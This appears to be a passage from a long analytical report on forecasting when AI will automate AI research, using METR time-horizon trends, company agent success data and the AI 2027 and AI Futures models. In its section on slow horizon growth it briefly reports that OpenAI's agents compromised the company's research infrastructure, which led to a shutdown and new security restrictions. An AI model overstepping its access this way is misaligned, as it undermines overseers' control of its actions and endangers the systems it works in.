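The two readings can lead to predictions that are years apart. Suppose agents have a 12-hour horizon on checkable software and a 15-minute horizon on some messier kind of work, which is therefore 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, agents will reach 12 hours on the messier work in less than two years. If the horizon on the messier work doubles only once a year, they will need more than five and a half years, and by then the software horizon will be far longer.

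The case for a fixed lag rests on growth rates. Models improved about equally fast on METR's tidier and messier tasks. They also improved about equally fast on software, science questions and computer use, even though their horizons in these areas differed by up to a factor of 100. If most progress comes from general improvements, such as better reasoning and better recovery from mistakes, it should help with nearly all work, including work that no benchmark covers.

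The way companies train their models gives a reason to doubt that results on software tasks carry over to other work. Newsroom America's article points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. If recent progress came mainly from this kind of training, models' performance on checkable work would pull further ahead of their performance on other work. The slower rise in acceptable code fits this explanation, though weakly. So does Naam's claim that horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI have grown much more slowly than forecasts implied.

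Both mechanisms probably operate, since skills a model learns from checkable tasks can partly carry over to other work. The two kinds of work also don't divide neatly into software and everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

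The evidence better supports a fixed lag for work that is somewhat messier than METR's tasks but still has a fairly clear result. This includes most programming, after allowing for the time needed to bring code up to a project's standards. There is too little evidence to support either interpretation for work that depends on judgment. Models have improved at such work, which counts against the view that they can't do it, but no one has measured how fast.

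Forecasters can estimate when an automated coder will arrive by starting from METR's trend and adding a delay, because there is some evidence that most of the skills it needs improve at a common rate. A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, and METR's trend gives no reliable way to estimate how much delay to add for that.

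## How long a task agents complete in real AI research

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at the work their researchers give them. Naam calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas benchmark trends imply several hours. He is probably right that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests. His claim that the gap is growing is much less certain because it depends on a few months of data from one company.

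### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's tasks are jobs that its staff gave to coding agents as part of their work. Its September 2026 report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether each job succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the jobs by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded jobs whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

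In the September report, success rates generally rose between January and July across several ranges of task length. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's November report extends the series to October and gives the share of jobs that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
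| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They did worst, at 25%, on code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The iXBT article also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and evaluated.

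TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks between August and October, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

The high score for monitoring may be weak evidence that agents can do long tasks. A person might spend four hours watching a training run only because the run lasts four hours. Four hours of writing serving code requires many more decisions, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

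### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares both companies' data with what one would predict from benchmarks.

He starts from METR's 80% horizon, which had reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. He estimates the horizon of newer models from their ECI scores. He then finds the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time. He adjusts OpenAI's result upward because some jobs fail when a researcher's request is ambiguous or impossible, or when one of the agent's tools breaks.

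| | 80% horizon on company work | Benchmark-based estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | about 9 hours | 33 times |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 times |

The estimates in hours are Naam's horizons multiplied by his ratios. He puts the gap between real work and the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 100-fold.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close a gap this large fairly quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on company work double every four months, they will reach today's benchmark-based estimate in 20 months. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his second claim, that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. If this slower growth continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

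Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the ECI conversion. METR has not directly measured a 9-hour horizon at 80% success. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the 4 hours for Mythos Preview. This comparison doesn't require extending the benchmark trend, but it probably understates the gap because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

The adjustment for impossible jobs also matters greatly at 80%. If one job in ten can't be done, an agent that completes 80% of the others will score only 72% overall. If one in five can't be done, the agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. METR removes faulty tasks when it finds them, but nobody does the same for a researcher's bad requests. Naam finds that the uncertainty in his adjustment hardly changes his conclusions. That seems right for the existence of a large gap, but less so for its exact size.

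### Whose working time the hours measure

METR mostly measured task lengths by timing skilled people who were new to the code. OpenAI estimated its task lengths, and "the time a human would take" could mean the time needed by the researcher who assigned the task or by a capable engineer who has never seen the project. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

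If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, much of the gap comes from using two different units. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times. If the estimates describe a newcomer, the full gap remains. Naam mentions this problem but puts the difference at no more than tenfold, which would leave a gap of about three times at OpenAI and four at Google. The contractor comparison covers five tasks, too few to establish how much of the gap the difference in units explains.

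Google's estimates may differ from OpenAI's in the same way. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and broken tools, but describes no such adjustment for Google's. So the gap between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's 9 is poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

Although Naam criticizes their forecasts, he credits both METR and the *AI 2027* team with recognizing that times on a benchmark might not match times in real work. METR (2026) noted in July that agents might solve many textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms. This supports Naam's view that benchmarks overstate what agents can do inside an AI company, but we can't infer from it how quickly that ability is growing.

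### Jobs that succeed with human help

In OpenAI's November figures, a job counts as a success only if the agent finished it alone. METR's tests don't allow help either, but METR writes complete instructions in advance. A researcher can give an agent one vague sentence, look at the first result and then explain what was missing. If the classifier treats that explanation as an intervention, the job doesn't count, even if the agent did nearly all the work.

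Counting jobs that succeeded with help could raise the October success rate considerably. In the September data, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour jobs involved an intervention. If the same was true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of these jobs would have succeeded. The share of successes that needed help may have fallen by then, which would make the total lower.

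OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because this definition allows a person to step in, the horizon for unassisted work could still be much shorter. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, also under human supervision. By that standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That 26% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46% or 35%.

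Counting interventions as failures makes sense for predicting when AI could replace a company's coding staff, but not for predicting how much agents speed up the staff who remain. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting a six-hour job has still saved most of a day.

OpenAI's researchers appear to find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and more than two thirds averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career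 engineer and a model from 2024.

These choices were hypothetical, and the staff who made them work for the company that sells the agents. But they suggest that an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is a poor guide to how much a supervised agent is worth.

OpenAI's classifier could also be counting too many jobs as successes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. METR found the same problem when it had maintainers review code that had passed its tests. If the classifier misses such mistakes, the true success rates are lower and the gap is wider than Naam thinks. Leaving out jobs with uncertain outcomes probably also biases the sample toward work that is easy to check.

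### What researchers choose to delegate

METR tests old and new models on the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers give their agents whatever tasks seem worth delegating that month. OpenAI warns that changes in which tasks they delegate may explain part of the rise in success rates.

A shift toward easier kinds of work would raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the agents. The September report describes notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November data. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 35% of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of jobs would raise the overall success rate from 39% to 48%.

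Researchers may also have learned which jobs agents handle well and how to describe those jobs. That would raise success rates too, but it would be a real gain for the company.

Growing trust in agents can make their success rate understate how much they have improved. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human partly corrects for this, since a six-hour task is compared only with others of four to eight hours. But tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Early in the year, a researcher might have delegated a six-hour task only if it was routine, while by October the same person might have delegated a harder one.

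These effects push in opposite directions, and the published success rates don't show which is larger. OpenAI could find out by saving a sample of jobs from March, with the code as it was then, and running its newest agents on them.

### Whether the gap is growing

In OpenAI's results, success doubled on two-to-four-hour jobs and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam's claim that the 80% horizon grew slowly can be true despite these gains if agents improved mainly on long jobs and remained unreliable on short ones.

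A rough calculation draws METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, without Naam's adjustment. It uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. The October curve is flatter than the March curve, with a much longer 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
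| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The last two rows use the same slope for both months, as METR's researcher and Nguyen and Fithian did for different models. The resulting curves are within 1.5 percentage points of all four published success rates, but their 80% horizon quadruples in seven months, about as fast as METR's recent trend. The success rates for long jobs are therefore consistent with both Naam's claim and its opposite, because they are too far from 80% to show where the 80% horizon lies.

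The success rate on short jobs should be much more informative, but changes in how researchers delegate could distort it. As agents improve, a researcher may combine several easy ten-minute jobs into one longer request. A larger share of the remaining short jobs would then be awkward ones, such as fixing a mistake an agent has just made. The success rate could therefore stall even as agents kept improving.

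New security restrictions are also a plausible reason for the slow growth over the months that Naam compares. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions, so teams had to rebuild their workflows. In August, it required its Astra model to run in research environments with higher security. An agent that lost access to a tool it needed could fail a job it would have completed in June, even if it was just as capable. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened.

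OpenAI changed its method between the September and November reports, so the two series can't simply be joined. Google's chart covers only one period, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The choice of 80% also matters. Naam reproduces an estimate by Todd that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 14 to 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours in the table, about half the gap that Naam finds at 80%. On the same reading of OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original trend of seven months. The 80% figures give good reason for worry to a forecaster who needs agents to work reliably without supervision, but they are much weaker evidence that agents'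 progress on real research has slowed.

### Where the research ideas come from

A success rate for delegated jobs, even a correct one, does not cover the decision to do those jobs. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment and experiment planning.

AI agents may be starting to contribute research ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested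 a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections about a few ideas, and it's hard to assign credit for an idea that came out of a conversation.

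## From the trend to a date for automated AI research

To turn METR's trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon and a doubling time, both of which METR has measured with wide margins of error. The forecaster must also guess how long a horizon an AI needs before it can take over the research, and decide how much to allow for real research being harder than METR's tasks, usually by requiring a longer horizon. These two judgments can move the date by years.

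### Extending the line

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work, 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings longer, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings longer. The table extends the trend using two doubling times, the original seven months and METR's estimate of 3.6 months for models since 2024 on its first task set. The 80% rows start from the same model's 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

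| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 3.8 | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| One work-year at 50% | 7.4 | mid-2030 | spring 2028 |
| One month at 80% | 7.2 | spring 2030 | spring 2028 |
| One work-year at 80% | 10.7 | spring 2032 | spring 2029 |

The starting horizon is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so a one-month horizon is 5.1 doublings away at the low end and 1.3 at the high end. That difference amounts to 13 months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one.

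Kwa and colleagues made this kind of calculation in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. They chose one month as the target partly because Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts at month-long tasks would surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Their forecast covers only software tasks. Its central estimate is mid-2029, based on 7.4 doublings of seven months each. The paper's discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, though its introduction extends the range to mid-2031. Extrapolating the 2024–2025 trend instead gives about a 50% chance of reaching a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

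The forecast depends on the trend continuing and the results carrying over to real software work. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from these two conditions. The two-year interval excludes that uncertainty and mainly reflects the choice of tasks, models and statistical method. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the date would move by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

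### The two models behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out two ways to estimate the arrival date of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. To reach it, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents don't have to choose the experiments.

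The simpler model extrapolates METR's 80% horizon. It starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run rate and the faster recent one. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would stay exponential, a 10% chance that it would be slower, and a 45% chance that it would be faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, gave similar chances.

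They disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought an AI could automate large coding projects once it succeeded at 80% of tasks that take the best programmers six months. He raised the requirement to ten work-years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, to allow for METR's longer human times and tidier tasks. Jurkovic required only a month and a half. He noted that the people in METR's study had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, and he thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate much of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

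| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With constant doublings, that costs 28 months. With shrinking doublings, it costs only eight.

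They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR tests. They made a much larger adjustment for AI speeding up its own development before the milestone. The AI Futures Project reports that with Lifland's median settings, the full model gave September 2028 for exponential growth, about two and a half years earlier than the table implies, and January 2027 for faster-than-exponential growth, just over one year earlier.

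The other model, called benchmarks and gaps, explicitly accounts for the difference between tests and real work. It starts from the date AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic expected to be around 2026. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, counted in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates.

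| Gap after RE-Bench (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks about a month long | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

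The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected the long tasks to take less time than Lifland did, but allowed three times as long for work with poor feedback. No benchmark measured that gap, so the estimates are based mostly on intuition.

*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that this method has a bad record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. It replies that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clear beforehand that an AI could solve them and still fall far short of superhuman coding. But only the last row of the table allows for undiscovered gaps, and Lifland's 5.5 months looks small given that such gaps have surprised forecasters before.

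### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed the code and published a long list of objections. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticized the faster-than-exponential curve in particular, arguing that it reached its end almost regardless of the starting horizon and fitted past data poorly.

The first objection is that METR's measurement, the apparent basis of the forecast, hardly affects the answer in these simulations. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028 wherever it starts. Suppose the best agent in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones. Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive 27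 months later if the doubling time were constant, but only four months later if it shrank.

We can check the curve against past data by running it backwards, so that each earlier doubling takes 11% longer than the one after it. The doubling time then averages about nine and a half months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compared with five to seven months in METR's data. For the curve to fit, GPT-2's horizon would have had to be about nine seconds, but METR estimated it at two.

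*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a forecast has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too close a match. That is a fair answer to the objection about fit, since a trend can change, but it doesn't address the first objection, about whether the forecast uses its own data. *The practical value of flawed models* had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero in its trial of the simulation, because the curve looked suspicious.

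The forecasters replied that their model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticize the reasoning behind *AI 2027*. Lifland added that anyone who enters a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already faster than exponential, because the reasons to expect such growth are stronger at long horizons. This is sensible, but the original code didn't link the two settings.

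Lifland's revision, dated May 2025, made the chance of faster growth rise with the horizon, which moved the simpler model's median five months later. Allowing for diminishing returns, where improvements take more research effort as the easy ones run out, added another 13 months. Together with some smaller changes, these moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring these changes. The critique's author, titotal, had written most of it before the revised model appeared, and thought the revision addressed some of the objections but left most of them unanswered.

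In December 2025 the forecasters reported another mistake, in how the code estimated AI's effect on research speed partway to the milestone. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speed-up halfway should have been 1.87. The code produced 3.06, which made the median about nine months too early.

### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

The AI Futures Project kept a faster-than-exponential curve in its later model because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. If an AI's horizon is defined as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person, an AI that outperforms people at every length has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so for such an AI to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially or jump suddenly.

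AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* supports this by comparing AI to human programmers, arguing that a poor programmer can't write short or long programs, while a good one can write both. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly thought that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If AI develops the same general skills, later doublings of its time horizon should be easier. METR also thinks there is a good argument that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow.

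One problem is that the argument uses a horizon defined by comparison with people, while METR records how often an agent succeeds, whether or not a person would do better. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI slightly better than people at every length could still have a finite 50% horizon by METR's measure. Lifland and Jurkovic concede this in a footnote, though they add that horizons might still become extremely long.

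An automated coder also doesn't need an infinite horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog calculated that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software can complete at most a ten-year task. An AI that succeeded at 80% of such tasks would be superhuman. If horizons start growing faster only once they reach several years, the speedup may come too late to affect the date. Growth could even slow before then if agents have to train extensively on tasks of each new length.

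The measurements so far can't distinguish the curves. From March 2025 to February 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implied 2.4 doublings, and a shrinking one implied 2.7. METR's 80% horizon had risen by about 2.2 doublings with Opus 4.6, and by 4 doublings with Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. These two models differ by far more than the curves do. By March 2027, the constant doubling time implies an 80% horizon of about 10 hours, and the shrinking one implies about 37 hours. That gap is large enough to detect, but METR would need many tasks longer than the 30-hour maximum in TH1.1.

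It is therefore plausible that growth will eventually speed up, and forecasters have good reason to include that possibility. But the argument doesn't show when the change should begin or how sharp it should be. The 10% in the *AI 2027* model was a guess, and it had a very large effect on the result.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier timeline models with a new one. A forecaster chooses the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, and the model uses the METR trend to convert it into a required amount of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model then simulates AI research, including growth in chips, research staff and help from AI, to estimate when effective compute will reach that amount. A slowdown in chip supply therefore delays the estimated date,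 which doesn't happen when someone extends the line on METR's chart.

The forecast accounts for real work being harder than METR's tasks only through the choice of required horizon. Kokotajlo initially required a three-year horizon and assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, with later doublings getting shorter. This gave an automated coder in late 2029. When he made growth purely exponential and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, it moved back to 2030. Each change moved the date by four or five years, and the evidence doesn't clearly rule out any of these assumptions.

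To show how the new model differs from the old one, the AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median settings. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
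| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this came from slower measured growth in the 80% horizon. The forecasters say that better modeling changed their views more than new evidence did. This is a good reason to be cautious about any date from such a model, since a later revision could change it just as much.

### How long a horizon is long enough

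In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Three years is 1.6 doublings longer than one, so the trend reaches the required horizon about six months sooner if the horizon doubles every four months, and 11 months sooner if it doubles every seven.

He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon grows from 70 minutes to three work-years at a constant doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about a year and a half, so it mattered more in this update than the change in the required horizon. But the required horizon could be wrong by much more than a factor of three. Going from the low end to the high end of Kokotajlo's earlier range, one month to 100 years, delays the date by more than three years even with a four-month doubling time. Changing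 the doubling time from four months to seven delays a one-year horizon by somewhat less, about 32 months.

Forecasters will also learn the doubling time from new models, but they can't know the required horizon until a model actually replaces a company's programmers. Until then, they have to judge it from their impressions of current agents. Kokotajlo was probably right to take Opus 4.6 into account, but nothing in METR's data implies one year instead of three.

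A required horizon of a month or a year is also meaningful only for a particular set of tasks and success rate. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that the 50% horizon on these tasks is months, but the 90% horizon is only hours or days. METR's trend doesn't reach a one-month horizon until 2027 at the earliest. Agents have already reached it on these tasks at the 50% success rate, and companies still need their programmers.

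### METR's model without horizons

Thomas Kwa avoided the problem in February 2026 by leaving time horizons out. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it predicts what share of AI research and development is automated. METR gives its two equations, written here with E for the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

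f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the automated share of the work. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to success rates. It makes the automated share rise toward 100% as effective compute (C × S) grows, and v sets how quickly it rises.

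People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when half the work is automated, they have twice as much time for each remaining task, and when 99% is automated, they have 100 times as much. But the exponent α is around 0.2 in METR's ranges, and 100 to the power of 0.2 is about 2.5, so automating 99% of the work would make software improve only about 2.5 times as fast if computing power and everything else stayed the same. In Kwa's simulations, growth in computing power contributes more to research output than growth in labor.

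A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. A 17-fold increase, in the middle of that range, takes about 13 months. Further 17-fold increases bring automation to 88%, then 95%, then 98%, and 99% comes soon after. Starting from 37.5% automation, reaching 99% takes a little under six years, until late 2031. The simulation's median is 2032 because growth in computing power slows after 2029.

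Most of the assumptions are deliberately conservative. Kwa assumes that AI never automates all of the work, that progress on automated tasks can't make up for delays on the others, and that growth gets no boost from time horizons rising faster than exponentially. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His own model gives a later date only if he assumes both that automation responds slowly to better AI and that improvements quickly get harder to find.

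The parameters are still educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model. He assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of the work by January 2026. In his model, the automated share equals the share of time AI saves. METR's second trial with open-source developers estimated savings of 18% for one group and 4% for the other. If those figures applied to AI companies, 99% automation would come roughly one to three years later. The true savings were probably larger, but the example shows that a starting share can be nearly as hard to establish as a required horizon.

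Kwa could not test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. Even a rough comparison of the automated share at two dates would help. If the share was 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the same S-shaped curve would reach 99% in late 2031, close to the result above. If it was already 30% at the start of 2025, progress has been much slower, and the curve would not reach 99% until well after 2036.

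### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project also thought the required time horizon and the shape of the growth curve were too uncertain to rely on alone, so it added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be.

It gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

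The advantage is that the date depends much less on the target uplift. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift from an automated coder at 32, and using that figure instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The present uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower figure from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest possible value. Starting from that value, an automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

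The growth rate is also uncertain, because it comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months, because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

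If the staff exaggerated to the same degree in both surveys, the growth rate wouldn't change much, but the surveys weren't equally representative. The first figure is a median for 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. METR's first trial also found that developers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. Uplift is better to forecast than the time horizon because it is much closer to what a company wants to know, but so far the data on it are worse.

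For the revenue method, the forecasters estimate how much the leading AI company would earn when it achieved an automated coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they can convert a revenue target into a capability level. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow, and they use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

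Companies report revenue more often than anyone measures uplift, but revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to coding ability, such as when a company raises its profit margin or shifts chips from research to serving customers. The revenue target is also a guess, about as uncertain as the required horizon.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for an automated coder. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the parameters without working out the results. But the methods aren't fully independent, because he chose all the parameters with a date already in mind and all three methods rely on the same simulation of growth in effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling on his own estimates. If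 computing power or software efficiency grows more slowly than the forecasters expect, all three dates will be too early. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would delay the milestone further.

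## From automated research to a fast takeoff

People draw two conclusions from the horizon trend and often treat them as one. The first is that AI will soon be able to do AI research, because agents' horizons are getting longer. The second is that AI must already be speeding up its own development, because horizons now double faster than they used to. Only evidence for the second is directly relevant to takeoff speed, because automated research could arrive in 2028 and lead either to superintelligence within months or to decades of ordinary progress.

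The faster doubling is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research because it began too early. Horizons started growing faster around 2024, and even in early 2025 METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not conclusively above zero. A change in training methods fits the timing better. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models best describe METR's horizons and two other measures of capability. It also found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. To show that AI speeds up AI research, forecasters need data from late 2025 onward, preferably from inside a company.

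### A simple model of the feedback loop

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. A simple model shows why. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software quality doubles, meaning that the software needs half as much computing power to reach a given level of capability, the same chips can do twice as much research.

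But improvements also get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. To double the quality again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Since the last doubling, effort has also been building up twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

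| *r* | Growth in total effort needed per doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 5 years |
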